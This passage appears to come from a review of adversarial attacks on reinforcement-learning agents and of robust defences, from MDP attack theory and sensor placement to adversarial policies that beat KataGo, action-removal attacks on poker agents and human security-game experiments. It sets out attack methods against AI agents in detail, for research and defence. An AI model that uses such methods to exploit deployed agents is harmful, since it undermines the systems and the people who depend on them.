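Here a is the victim's action, B(s, a) is the set of actions that the attacker can substitute for it, and s′ is the next state. The victim gains nothing by randomising, because the attacker sees the chosen action before changing it. The calculation takes polynomial time, and a similar one covers attacks on states and rewards.

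In games of fixed length, working backwards can fail to find the best defence against an attacker whose gain isn't always the victim's loss, although McMahan and colleagues state that it finds one. Suppose the attacker first chooses state X or state Y. In Y, the victim gets 5 and the attacker 1. In X, the victim can cooperate, which gives it 1 and the attacker 2, or refuse, which gives both nothing. Working backwards, the victim cooperates in X, so the attacker chooses X and the victim gets 1. If the victim instead commits in advance to refusing in X, the attacker chooses Y and the victim gets 5. Such a commitment can't help against an attacker whose gain is always the victim's loss.

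False observations make the defence problem NP-hard, even if the victim needs only an approximately optimal policy and considers only memoryless policies. The proof starts with any decision problem in which an agent sees only part of the state. It then gives the agent sensors that detect the whole state, and adds an attacker whose only option is to replace each reading with the partial information from the original problem. This attacker has no decisions to make, so defending against it is the same as solving the original problem. Finding a good memoryless policy for such problems was already known to be NP-hard. The attacker's own problem stays easy because it sees the true state and knows the victim's policy.

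McMahan and colleagues illustrate the theory on a ten-by-ten grid, where an agent must cross between opposite corners within 20 steps and avoid cells of lava. The agent receives 1 for each step at the goal and −20 for entering lava. Its best policy without an attacker is worth 3. The attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored regions of the grid. It can reduce the value to −100 by falsifying observations, to 0 by changing the agent's position, and to −160 by changing the agent's actions.

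The computed defence is worth 3 even under attack because it follows a path between the two regions. The agent gives up no value for this protection only because one of the shortest paths is safe. If every path crossed an unmonitored region, the agent would have to accept some loss. McMahan and colleagues caution that even an optimal defence may help little against a very powerful attacker, and that better detection is then needed to restrict what the attacker can do.

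### Placing sensors against a hidden intruder

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) models an intruder who is already inside a network. An attack graph shows which components the intruder can reach from each compromised one. The defender chooses where to place a limited number of sensors but doesn't know where the intruder is, so it treats every starting point except the targets as equally likely. The intruder keeps moving until the defender returns at a random time. At the paper's rates, the intruder has time for each further step with probability 2/3, so if no sensor is in the way, it can complete a two-step route 44% of the time and a five-step route 13% of the time.

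If the intruder knows where the sensors are, its problem is a Markov decision process. Let x(v) be 1 if the defender places a sensor on component v and 0 otherwise, and let u(s) be the intruder's probability of success from state s, in which it occupies v. The defender minimises the average of u over the starting points, subject to

u(s) ≥ (1 − x(v)) Σ P(s′ | s, a) u(s′) for every move a

The constraint multiplies two unknowns, one of which, x(v), is either 0 or 1. The product is therefore either zero or the value of the other unknown, which a few linear inequalities can express exactly. This makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers can handle for moderately sized networks.

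Kouam and Rass also consider intruders with less information. An intruder who knows nothing about the sensors assumes that every possible location is equally likely to have one. The defender computes the route this intruder would take and tests every placement against it. In a third version, the intruder has beliefs about the sensors that the defender has influenced with false clues. The defender knows only the distribution of these beliefs, so it draws a sample of them and chooses the placement that works best on average. About 740 draws are enough to estimate the intruder's success against a given placement to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

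An example from Kouam and Rass shows how false clues can help a defender. The intruder can reach its target through component B or component C, each with a success probability of 0.80, or by a longer route with a probability of 0.35. The defender has one sensor. An intruder who knows where the sensor is avoids it and succeeds with probability 0.80. But if the defender places the sensor at B and false clues make C seem slightly more likely to have it, the intruder goes through B and fails. This version reverses the clues in the published example, where the intruder chooses the route that seems more heavily guarded, because that choice contradicts the paper's formula.

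The trick works only if the intruder trusts the clues, since an intruder who suspected them could go through C. The defender could protect itself without deception by placing the sensor on B or C with equal probability each time. If the intruder knew these probabilities but not the current location, its chance of success would be at most 0.40. Kouam and Rass exclude random placement because they consider it hard for companies to implement.

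They applied the model to a robot arm with 9 components and 9 connections in its attack graph, a mobile warehouse robot with 16 and 24, and Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application with 33 and 57. They compared the computed sensor placements with random ones and with a simple rule of guarding the shortest routes. With five sensors on the warehouse robot, the intruder succeeded with probability 0.025 against the computed placement and 0.167 against the shortest-route rule. On Unguard, the probabilities were 0.09 and 0.275.

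When the same model chooses and scores the placements, the computed placement must do at least as well as the alternatives, so only the size of the difference is informative. The difference was largest where the network offered several routes. On Unguard, guarding the shortest route diverted the intruder to another, while a sensor on a shared database covered two kinds of attack. For the warehouse robot, where many routes pass through a bottleneck, all three assumptions about the intruder's information led to the same placement, so a defender wouldn't need to know what the intruder believes.

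### Attacks missing from the model

All these probabilities depend on the attack graph. The Unguard graph came from an AI security tool, and Kouam and Rass report that its different agents produced different graphs. They used the graph from an agent suited to planning multi-step attacks. If that agent missed a route, the calculation gives an attack along it a probability of zero, however easy that attack would be in practice. The model also assumes that sensors never fail. If a sensor missed one intrusion in five, the intruder who took the guarded route in the example would succeed with probability 0.16 instead of 0.

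An analyst can instead start with a broad list of threats and shorten it during operation. Choi and Li (2025), in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*, do this for an unmanned surveillance aircraft. The list for each location includes several kinds of threat, such as a radar that is always on or one that switches on and off. The aircraft first plans for the worst of them, then drops those that no longer fit its observations. In simulations, it collected more information and was detected less often than aircraft that planned for a single threat model or for a fixed set.

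The guarantee holds only while the true threat remains on the list. Choi and Li assume that each threat follows a fixed pattern and doesn't respond strategically to the aircraft. A real opponent could imitate a harmless radar until the aircraft had ruled out the dangerous one, then start acting like the dangerous one.

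## Experiments with trained agents

Many games have too many states to compute the worst attack exactly, so researchers train an attacker by reinforcement learning and measure how much harm it does. A successful attack proves that the victim has a weakness, but a failed one doesn't prove that it has none, because a better attacker might succeed.

### Robust training under noise and new conditions

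Zhang and colleagues tested robust training in simple simulated worlds where agents chase one another or gather at landmarks. They adapted MADDPG, a standard algorithm that trains agents together and lets them act separately afterwards. In their robust version, each agent's nature is a neural network that learns to supply damaging rewards, which the agent then learns from.

They added random noise to the rewards and measured how well the agents did their tasks. In one task, an agent and an adversary compete to occupy a target. The table shows the average number of steps per episode that the agent spent on the target against an adversary trained with ordinary MADDPG. M3DDPG is a variant that trains agents to handle changes in the opponents' policies but not errors in the rewards.

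| Agent's training | No noise | Noise level 1 | Noise level 2 | Noise level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 16.76 | 6.23 | 3.75 | 1.37 |
| M3DDPG | 16.67 | 9.61 | 4.19 | 1.47 |
| Robust | 5.05 | 10.15 | 7.21 | 5.35 |

The robust agent did better than the ordinary agent at all three noise levels but much worse without noise. The difference without noise is the clearest in the table, since the two agents' 95% confidence intervals overlap at every noise level. Robust training did not have this drawback in a task where three agents had to cover three landmarks. All the methods succeeded almost every time without noise, and the robust one kept a much higher success rate when the noise was strong.

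The noise stayed within bounds, as the theory requires, but it was random rather than worst-case. The experiment also provides little evidence about opponents, because replacing the adversary with one trained by another method changed an agent's time on the target by at most about 0.3 steps.

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test, on teams whose members share one reward. Such a team can do worse when each agent plans for the model that is worst for itself. Suppose the team's reward is the sum of what two agents bring in, and each agent has a safe action worth 1. Agent 1's risky action is worth 3 in model X and 0 in model Y, while agent 2's is worth 0 in X and 3 in Y. If each agent plans for its own worst case, both play safe and the team gets 2, although it would get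 3 in either model if both took the risk. Qu and colleagues therefore train all the agents against the model that is worst for the team as a whole.

Agents learned to control heating and cooling in a simulated building under one set of conditions and were then tested in other climates and seasons. The baselines were three standard algorithms, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, which differ in how they combine the agents' value estimates. When the season changed, robust training with a total-variation set raised the normalised score by 0.02 to 0.05. When both climate and season changed, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.63 for VDN, from 0.48 to 0.52 for QMIX and from 0.65 to 0.73 for QTRAN. The gain for QMIX is smaller than the standard error of either score. A rival robust method, which trains on several environments, scored 0.62 with VDN, about the same as the new method.

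Qu and colleagues also trained with a contamination set, in which nature chooses the next state freely with probability ρ. They assume that the worst state has value zero, so the training rule is the ordinary one with a discount factor of γ(1 − ρ) instead of γ. Any benefit from this version may therefore come from giving less weight to the distant future. The contamination version helped less than the total-variation version in all the building tests with a new season, and with VDN it scored slightly below the ordinary algorithm when only the season changed.

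Their guarantee holds only if the test environment lies inside the uncertainty set. They don't show that the new climates and seasons lie inside it, and they chose the set's size by checking performance in two other climates. In a second experiment, on a StarCraft map, they added noise to each agent's observations of the enemy's position, and small uncertainty sets again improved the results. These gains outside the training conditions are an encouraging sign that uncertainty sets help with model error. But neither Zhang and colleagues nor Qu and colleagues tested their agents against an attacker trained to defeat them.

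### Opponents that search for one victim's mistakes

In 2019, Gleave and colleagues introduced adversarial policies, which are trained to beat one fixed victim. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker as learning to minimise the reward of a victim that has finished training. The attacker needs to play well only against that victim.

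*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes the best-known example, an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. KataGo learns by playing against itself and chooses its moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches. The attacker could give KataGo's network any position and see the output, but it couldn't see the network's weights or change the rules. It trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.

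The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which is enough for superhuman play. The attacker still won more than half when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the same attacker loses to amateurs.

The attacker first lets KataGo surround a group of the attacker's stones, then encircles the surrounding stones. KataGo has many chances to save them but doesn't detect the danger. One of the researchers, an experienced player, learned to carry out this attack without computer help and beat several superhuman programs.

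### Why self-play leaves such mistakes

Go is a zero-sum game, so an equilibrium policy is also a security strategy. A program that followed such a policy would win at least half its games on average when the players alternate colours, no matter how strangely its opponent played. The attack therefore shows that KataGo's policy is far from an equilibrium, although KataGo beats every human player under normal conditions.

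Self-play can hide a policy's weakness against a worst-case opponent. Suppose an opponent can either play normally, which gives both sides an even chance, or make an odd move that loses if the victim answers correctly and wins otherwise. If a program rates the odd move as bad, two copies of it will never play the move against each other, so they never practise the answer. Their results are even whether or not the program would answer correctly. If it would answer wrongly 97% of the time, an attacker who plays the odd move wins 97% of its games. An equilibrium policy has to answer correctly, because the opponent can always reach that position.

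In a discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced Go player wrote that all current neural-network programs misjudge the same final positions. The attacker spends much of the game in a theoretically lost position, but the victim doesn't take its chances to win. When both players in self-play share the misjudgement, neither has a reason to exploit it.

The two sides also search differently. Ordinary search in such programs uses the program's own network to predict the opponent's moves, as though the opponent were a copy of the program. The attacker's search uses the victim's network to predict the victim's moves. Only the attacker therefore has an accurate model of its opponent, as in an inception attack, although here no one has given the victim false information.

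### Attempts to defend Go programs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. For each, they trained new attackers against the defended program and gave them the same access as before.

KataGo's developer had already tried the first defence. Since December 2022, some of KataGo's self-play games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) have started from positions that occur in the encircling attack. The resulting networks beat the original attacker, but not new ones.

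The second defence used nine rounds of training. In each round, the victim learned to beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat the improved victim. Attackers took part in 18% of the victim's training games, and the rest were ordinary self-play.

| Victim | Attacker | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
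| December 2023 network, first defence | New attack without encirclement | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 network, first defence | Retrained encircling attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 network, more attack positions | Another encircling attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds | Final attacker from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
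| Same | Same | 4,096 | 4% |

The attack without encirclement tricks KataGo into giving away two stones when the rules will forbid it to recapture. Training this attacker took 6% as much computation as training the victim. Training the new attacker in the last two rows to reach 81% took less than 5% of the computation used to train its victim.

Defences and search make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained the last attacker for the equivalent of 1,401 days on one graphics processor and could not raise its win rate above 4% at 4,096 visits. But more search did not stop the final attacker of the nine rounds, and the May 2024 network lost most of its games against the attack designed for it, even with 65,536 visits. A defended program's record against old attackers is therefore a poor measure of its security.

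After nine rounds, the victim could beat the previous attackers, but changing the size or position of the encircled group was enough to mislead it again. A human beginner can learn to defend against all these variations from a short explanation. The network instead seemed to learn particular patterns rather than the general danger.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of neural network. KataGo and other vulnerable programs use convolutional networks, which process the board through small local filters. The researchers trained a professional-level program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it also lost to the encircling attack. This makes self-play, which the vulnerable programs share, a more likely cause, although the experiment did not test self-play itself.

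The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. None of the three defences removed the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that a robust Go program would probably need significant design changes.

### Bystanders and unfamiliar situations

An attacker can act through agents that aren't the victim's opponents. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystander agents that share the victims' environment but take no part in their task. The attacker could not alter the environment, read the victims' rewards or see the whole state. It rewarded the bystanders for visible signs of trouble, such as damage to the victims and delays in their task, and used a neural network to estimate this reward from partial observations.

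The attack reduced trained victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft maps. In driving simulations, it reduced their success by 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection. On one StarCraft map, bystanders trained with the new reward reduced the win rate by 80%, compared with 20% for those trained with a traditional reward. On another, bystanders trained with either reward reduced it by 90%. The victims' policies stayed fixed while the attackers learned, as in the attack on KataGo.

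In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) searched for difficult situations, instead of difficult opponents, for TiZero, a program trained to play simulated football. The method divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position. It repeatedly alters stored situations and keeps those where TiZero does worst compared with a reference policy. The failures it found include offside errors. The search requires control of the simulator, so it is more useful to a developer testing an agent than to an outside attacker.

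### Removing a victim's legal actions

In the experiments so far, the victim could choose any legal action. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studied an attacker that removes some of these actions before the victim chooses, as a failed motor or a disabled software function might. The attacker sees everything the victim sees, including the victim's private card. It can remove at most one action at a time and must leave at least one. The victim doesn't know that anyone is interfering.

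The main games are small versions of poker. In one, Leduc-5, players use ten cards of five ranks, and the victim can face 389 different situations. Kujur trained the victim with neural fictitious self-play, a method that trains an agent to respond to its opponents' average past behaviour and is designed to approach an equilibrium. Before the attack, the victim's average result was −0.13 per hand. Random removal reduced it to −0.89, and the trained attacker reduced it to −1.89, a drop about 2.3 times as large.

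For a single situation, Kujur estimates the damage as

(probability of reaching the situation) × (value of the best action − value of the action left)

If the victim reaches a situation in 20% of hands and loses 1 chip there by taking the remaining action instead of the best one, it loses about 0.2 chips per hand to the attack. This is an approximation because the victim can reduce the loss by changing its play elsewhere, and an opponent can increase it by adapting to the forced move.

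In Kuhn poker, the smallest game, each player receives a jack, queen or king and can only pass or bet, so removing one action forces the other. The attacker learned to make the victim call a bet with the jack, the worst card, and fold the king, the best one.

Choosing the right situations mattered more in larger games. Kujur trained another kind of victim, a deep Q-network, on four versions of Leduc poker. With about 50 situations, the victim scored −2.57 against the trained attacker and −1.17 under random removal. With 5,531 situations, the scores were −3.00 and −0.63. In a separate comparison on the smallest version, both attackers interfered in the same number of situations, and the trained one still did much more damage. But in Kuhn poker, the trained attacker had little advantage once it could interfere in three or more of the six situations. With four, the victim did worse under random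 removal (−0.41) than against the trained attacker (−0.28).

The attacker didn't need to see the victim's private card, but it did need control of the interface through which the victim acts. In Leduc poker, an attacker that saw only public information reduced a simpler learner's score from 0.05 to −1.71. The score fell to −2.30 when the attacker saw the card and to −0.98 under random removal.

The same learner scored −0.58 when the removals began only after training, but its score fell to −2.65 after it continued to train with them. Its opponent was also learning during this time and probably learned to exploit the forced moves. Removing actions also changes the game, and even a perfect player might lose the altered version. Without the equilibrium value of that version, it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the learner's mistakes.

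Two simple defences helped little or not at all. Random removals during training improved the score from −2.45 to −1.82, while training on a fixed set of random removals lowered it to −2.64. Kujur recommends protecting or duplicating the actions that matter most in situations the victim often reaches.

Kujur also reports that removing actions in Kuhn poker does about four times as much harm as replacing them after the victim has chosen. An attacker who can replace any action with any other can force every move that removal would force, so the result must depend on how Kujur limited or trained the replacement attacker.

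### Restricting the attacker to rational policies

In a cooperative task, an attacker can do harm without finding any weakness in the victim. In the following one-step game, based on an example from Lauffer and colleagues, both players receive the reward shown.

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim plays A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Victim plays B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

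A partner that only minimises the victim's reward plays E. The victim gets −1 whatever it does, so it learns nothing from training against this partner. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the attacker's policy to be a best response to at least one policy that the victim might have. This rules out E, because C or D is always better for the partner. If the victim plays A, the worst remaining choice for it is D, which is the partner's best response to B. Choosing A and B with equal probability guarantees the victim 0.5 against any rational partner.

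Enforcing this condition directly is difficult in large games. Lauffer and colleagues' method, called rational policy gradient, gives each attacker a training partner called a manipulator. The attacker is always trained to maximise its own reward with the manipulator. The method calculates how changes in the manipulator's policy would alter the attacker's next learning steps, and uses this to adjust the manipulator so that what the attacker learns will harm the real victim. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

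One experiment used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together. A victim trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the attacker. The victim's policy relied on the cooks moving around each other clockwise, but the attacker moved anticlockwise, so they blocked each other. Moving anticlockwise would work well with another partner, so the low score reflects a real weakness in the victim.

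Another test used a game in which two agents collect coins and earn a reward if their coins match. The agents couldn't see each other's position. The table shows the average reward of victims trained in different ways. The second rational attack searches for behaviour with which another agent does well but the victim does badly.

| Victim's training | Reward in training | Unrestricted attack | First rational attack | Second rational attack |
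|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against an attacker like the first | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against an attacker like the second | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted attacker reduced every victim's score to zero by refusing to collect coins, so that attack can't be used to compare the victims' robustness, but the rational attacks can. Training against the second kind of rational attacker lowered the victim's score by only 0.05 compared with self-play and greatly improved its result against that attack. However, the first rational attack barely exposed the self-play victim's weakness, so a high score against one rational attacker doesn't establish that a victim is safe against all of them. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that their method converges to truly rational policies.

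The restriction also depends on the attacker's rewards. In a one-step game, it excludes exactly the strategies that are strictly dominated under those rewards, which are the ones that common knowledge of rationality eliminates first. A saboteur who wants the task to fail has different rewards, so E may be its best choice, and the victim that randomises between A and B still gets −1 against E. An attacker who lies about its rewards is equally dangerous. In an inception attack, a victim trained only against partners rational under the false payoffs would never have practised against the action that exploits it.

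In a zero-sum game the restriction makes no difference, because the attacker's best response to the victim is already to minimise the victim's reward. The restriction is most useful for testing whether agents can work with unfamiliar partners who share their goals. Testing whether agents are protected against a deliberate saboteur requires a separate experiment, preferably using a task in which the victim can counter the sabotage.

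### The cost of expecting an all-knowing attacker

A defender who prepares for too strong an attacker can also lose. Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, measured this effect in simulated networks of 50 computers. The attacker spreads ransomware and wins if it controls more than 80% of the network. The defender can scan computers, make them harder to attack or restore them to a clean state. It also receives false alarms, and every action except waiting carries a penalty.

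Galinkin and colleagues trained two defenders, each against an attacker that learned alongside it. The pessimistic defender faced an attacker that saw everything the defender saw. The optimistic defender faced one that saw only the computers it controlled and their neighbours, and did not know how vulnerable those computers were. The researchers then tested each defender in 500 games against each kind of attacker, as well as against a scripted attacker that neither defender had faced in training.

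The optimistic defender did better on average than the pessimistic one. Both coped well with the scripted attacker, but the pessimistic defender did especially badly against the attacker with limited knowledge. The pessimistic defender used 41.9% of its actions to restore computers, the most expensive option, compared with 33.4% for the optimistic defender. It also spent less time making computers harder to attack.

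Part of this drop in performance may come from the training method. An exact worst-case strategy always has the best possible guarantee, but the pessimistic defender didn't find one. It learned to limit its losses but not to remove the attacker, and longer training made it worse. The experiment therefore shows how much performance is lost by training against an all-knowing attacker with this particular algorithm. A better algorithm might lose less while being just as cautious.

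Later experiments also found that performance depends on how cautious the agents are. In the StarCraft test of Qu and colleagues, the team's win rate rose as the researchers enlarged the uncertainty set, then fell when the set became too large. Those agents were preparing for errors in the environment, so the result doesn't show how much a network defender should assume an intruder knows. Galinkin and colleagues recommend basing that assumption on what real attackers are likely to know.

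## Evidence from people, language models and deployed defences

Researchers have tested the rationality assumption mainly on people playing simple attack games for small sums of money. In the largest of these experiments, only about a third of choices matched the target the standard model predicts.

### People choosing a door to rob

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) based the game in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* on the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. Three pirates guard eight doors, and the subject picks one door to rob. Each door has a reward for the subject if it is unguarded, a penalty if it is guarded, and separate payoffs for the pirates, all of which the subject can see. A program commits to a random schedule for the pirates. Before choosing, the subject sees 0, 5 or 20 of the pirates' past placements, or the exact probability that each door is guarded.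 The 218 subjects played 2,960 games. Those in the main experiment were engineering students, who started with $8 and won or lost 15 cents per point.

The researchers compared several ways of planning the schedule. DOBSS, the program in use at the airport, assumes the attacker picks the best door and breaks ties in the defender's favour. COBRA, their new method, assumes the attacker may pick any door within 2.5 points of the attacker's best, and plans for the one that is worst for the defender. It also allows for people who have seen few placements and assume the guards are spread evenly. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets how strongly COBRA relies on that assumption. The table shows results for one set of payoffs when subjects knew the exact probabilities.

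| Defender's plan | Predicted payoff | Payoff at the worst door | Subjects whose choice gave the defender at least the predicted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOBSS | 0.39 | −5 | 12.5% |
| COBRA, α = 0 | −0.36 | −4.58 | 70% |
| COBRA, α = 0.37 | −0.30 | −5 | 95% |
| Security strategy | −1.63 | −1.63 | 100% |

The defender averaged −2.19 with DOBSS and −0.33 with the second version of COBRA. The security strategy gives between −1.63 and −1, depending on the door, so it also did better than DOBSS. The simplest plan tested, guarding all the doors equally often, gives between −3.63 and 0.13.

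Irrationality explains only part of DOBSS's poor result. The published payoffs and guard probabilities imply that six of the eight doors were worth the same to the subject, about 1.4 points. A rational subject could choose any of them, but their value to the defender ranged from −4.57 to 0.39. If subjects had picked among these six at random, the defender would have averaged about −1. DOBSS also left two doors unguarded, each of which gave the subject a guaranteed 1 point. One of them lost the defender 5 points, so risk aversion alone could lead a subject to do serious damage.

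Subjects who had seen no guard placements behaved as if the guards were spread evenly across the doors. With a second set of payoffs, the defender's average payoff rose from −1.46 to 0.70 when COBRA relied fully on that assumption and concentrated the guards on the doors that looked most attractive. Such a schedule works only while it stays secret. Subjects who knew the guard probabilities exploited predictable schedules.

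COBRA's advantage also depended on the payoffs. Pita and colleagues designed three of the four payoff sets so that small deviations from the attacker's predicted choice would hurt the defender. In one of these, DOBSS did significantly better than COBRA when subjects knew the probabilities, but it no longer did when the researchers tried another value of α on 40 new subjects. The fourth set was zero-sum, so DOBSS coincided with the security strategy and an attacker's mistakes could only help the defender.

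### Quantal response

COBRA treats a door just inside its 2.5-point limit as a threat and largely ignores one just outside it. Quantal response avoids this sharp boundary by giving every action some probability and better actions more. If Uⱼ is the attacker's expected payoff from target j, the attacker chooses j with probability

qⱼ = exp(λUⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ)

where the sum runs over all the targets. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. The odds between two targets depend only on λ times the difference in their payoffs.

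Suppose one guard protects targets A and B. An attacker who avoids the guard gains 4 at A or 2 at B, and the defender loses 2 at A or 6 at B. If the attacker meets the guard, both get 0. When the guard is at A with probability 0.46, the attacker's expected gain is 4 × 0.54 = 2.16 at A and 2 × 0.46 = 0.92 at B, a difference of 1.24. With λ = 0.5, the odds of attacking A are exp(0.5 × 1.24), or about 1.9 to 1, so the attacker chooses A 65% of the time. With λ = 2, the odds are about 12 to 1 and the attacker chooses A 92% of the time.

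The table shows the defender's average payoff for three schedules: the best against an attacker with λ = 0.5, the best against one with λ = 2, and the best against a perfect attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour.

| Probability of guarding A | Attacker with λ = 0.5 | Attacker with λ = 2 | Perfect attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | −1.50 | −1.44 | −1.44 |
| 0.46 | −1.67 | −1.21 | −1.08 |
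| 0.67 | −2.33 | −2.33 | −0.67 at A, −4 at B |

In the last row, the attacker values both targets equally, so a quantal attacker splits its attacks evenly whatever its λ, and the defender gets much less than the −0.67 it planned for. A wrong guess about λ lowers the defender's payoff by far less than this. The defender's security strategy, which guards A a quarter of the time, gives −1.5 against any attacker. Planning for λ = 0.5 gains almost nothing over this strategy, while planning correctly for λ = 2 gains about 0.3.

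### Testing quantal response on people

*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar game with eight gates and three guards, run on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. The researchers tested ten schedules for each of seven sets of payoffs, with at least 80 people per game. Players saw the exact guard probabilities but learned their results only at the end. The λ that made earlier players' choices most probable was 0.55 for the researchers' own data and 0.76 for the data from Pita and colleagues.

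The table counts the payoff sets in which the schedule for λ = 0.55 earned the defender significantly more than a competing schedule, at the 5% level. None of the competing schedules did significantly better. Four of them rely on prospect theory, which holds that people feel losses more strongly than gains and overestimate small probabilities.

| Competing schedule prepares for | Sets in which quantal response did better |
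|---|---|
| A perfect attacker (DOBSS) | 6 of 7 |
| Any attack (security strategy) | 7 of 7 |
| Near-best attacks (COBRA) | 5 of 7 |
| The best target under prospect theory, usual parameters | 7 of 7 |
| The best target under prospect theory, fitted parameters | 6 of 7 |
| Near-best targets under prospect theory, usual parameters | 3 of 7 |
| Near-best targets under prospect theory, fitted parameters | 6 of 7 |

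One target shows where the advantage came from. It offered the attacker only 1 point for success and −10 for failure, so COBRA left it unguarded, but about 10% of players attacked it anyway. The defender lost 6 points in each of these attacks. The quantal schedule guarded the target 19% of the time, which raised the defender's average payoff there to −3.5.

Across the 70 games, people chose the target with the highest expected payoff 33% of the time, compared with 12.5% if they had chosen at random. Some of their other choices may have been equally good, since DOBSS creates ties. Under quantal response, the target with the highest expected payoff is also the most likely choice, so the model is no better at predicting a single choice. It does predict how the remaining choices are distributed.

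Later researchers changed their assumptions about what the attacker values. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes a version in which the attacker weighs the guard probability, reward and penalty separately instead of combining them into an expected payoff. It also describes MATCH, which needs no λ. When the attacker chooses a worse target, MATCH limits the defender's resulting loss to a fixed multiple of what the attacker gives up. Pita, John and colleagues proposed this kind of protection in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* as an alternative to modelling human decisions. Nguyen and others found in experiments that MATCH can do better than quantal response when λ is badly estimated.

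Students and online workers playing for cents may choose differently from terrorists or smugglers. The online workers received no feedback until the end, whereas real attackers can learn from each attempt. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises earlier models for ignoring how attackers adapt after successes and failures. A λ fitted to past attacks may therefore not describe later ones.

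### Decoys for an imperfect intruder

*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, August 2026) applied quantal response to decoys in computer networks. The defender places a decoy on one randomly chosen machine, and the attacker, who knows each machine's probability of getting the decoy, picks a machine. The main test used a simulated network of 16 machines with real, publicly listed vulnerabilities.

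The plans for a perfect attacker and a quantal attacker put decoys on the same five machines with nearly the same probabilities. The difference in payoff again comes from ties. The perfect-attacker plan makes the five machines equally attractive to the attacker, and its predicted payoff of −76.92 assumes that the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour. A quantal attacker splits its attacks evenly among them, so the defender gets about −77.4.

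Rahman and colleagues tested how the quantal plan performs when its model of the attacker is wrong.

| Actual attacker | Quantal plan's advantage over the perfect-attacker plan |
|---|---|
| Quantal, with λ guessed correctly or wrongly | 0.03 to 0.49 |
| Picks the near-best machine that is worst for the defender | Up to 1.08 |
| Plays a best response most of the time and chooses at random otherwise, or plays a best response to evenly spread decoys | −0.12 to −0.24 |

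The quantal plan won all 144 comparisons against quantal attackers in four versions of the game, with assumed and true values of λ from 0.5 to 50. With an older scoring system for vulnerabilities, the perfect-attacker plan did about 17 points worse because of ties, instead of half a point worse. Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46% to 175% when they vary the game's settings. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the main game, where even the largest advantage, 0.49, is less than 1% of the defender's loss.

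A more rational attacker isn't always more dangerous, because a perfect attacker's choice is easier to steer. On a smaller network, the defender's best payoff was −48.9 against a perfect attacker but −51.2 against one with λ = 0.5. The same happens with targets A and B above. If the guard always stays at B, the defender loses 1 on average against a random attacker. The defender loses 1.5 against an attacker with λ = 0.5 and 0.67 against a perfect attacker who breaks ties favourably.

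All of these attackers were simulated, and the values of λ came from experiments on physical security. Nobody has yet shown that real intruders divide their attacks among similar machines in this way.

### Patrol schedules in use

ARMOR, the system built around DOBSS, began scheduling security staff at the Los Angeles airport in August 2007, and a related system began assigning US air marshals to flights in October 2009. The US Coast Guard's PROTECT system was the first to use quantal response in the field. Its developers compared its patrol schedules with schedules made by hand and had a team of mock attackers assess the patrols. These evaluations can show whether patrols have become harder to predict, but they don't measure real attacks.

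The lack of attacks at a protected site is weak evidence that the schedule works. Suppose an airport would suffer a serious attack once every 20 years on average. The chance of three quiet years is then 86% if the schedule has no effect and 93% if it halves the risk. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should be only 52% confident after three quiet years that the schedule halves the risk. Attackers may also have moved to another site, or some other security measure may have deterred them.

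Poaching is frequent enough to measure by counting snares. In field tests of models that predict poaching, researchers have sent rangers to areas of higher and lower predicted risk and compared what they found. This shows whether a model predicts where poachers go, but not whether the patrols reduce poaching. A higher snare count could also mean either that poachers set more snares or that rangers searched more thoroughly. To measure the effect of a patrol schedule, researchers would have to assign it to some areas at random and search all the areas equally thoroughly.

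### Language models as security planners

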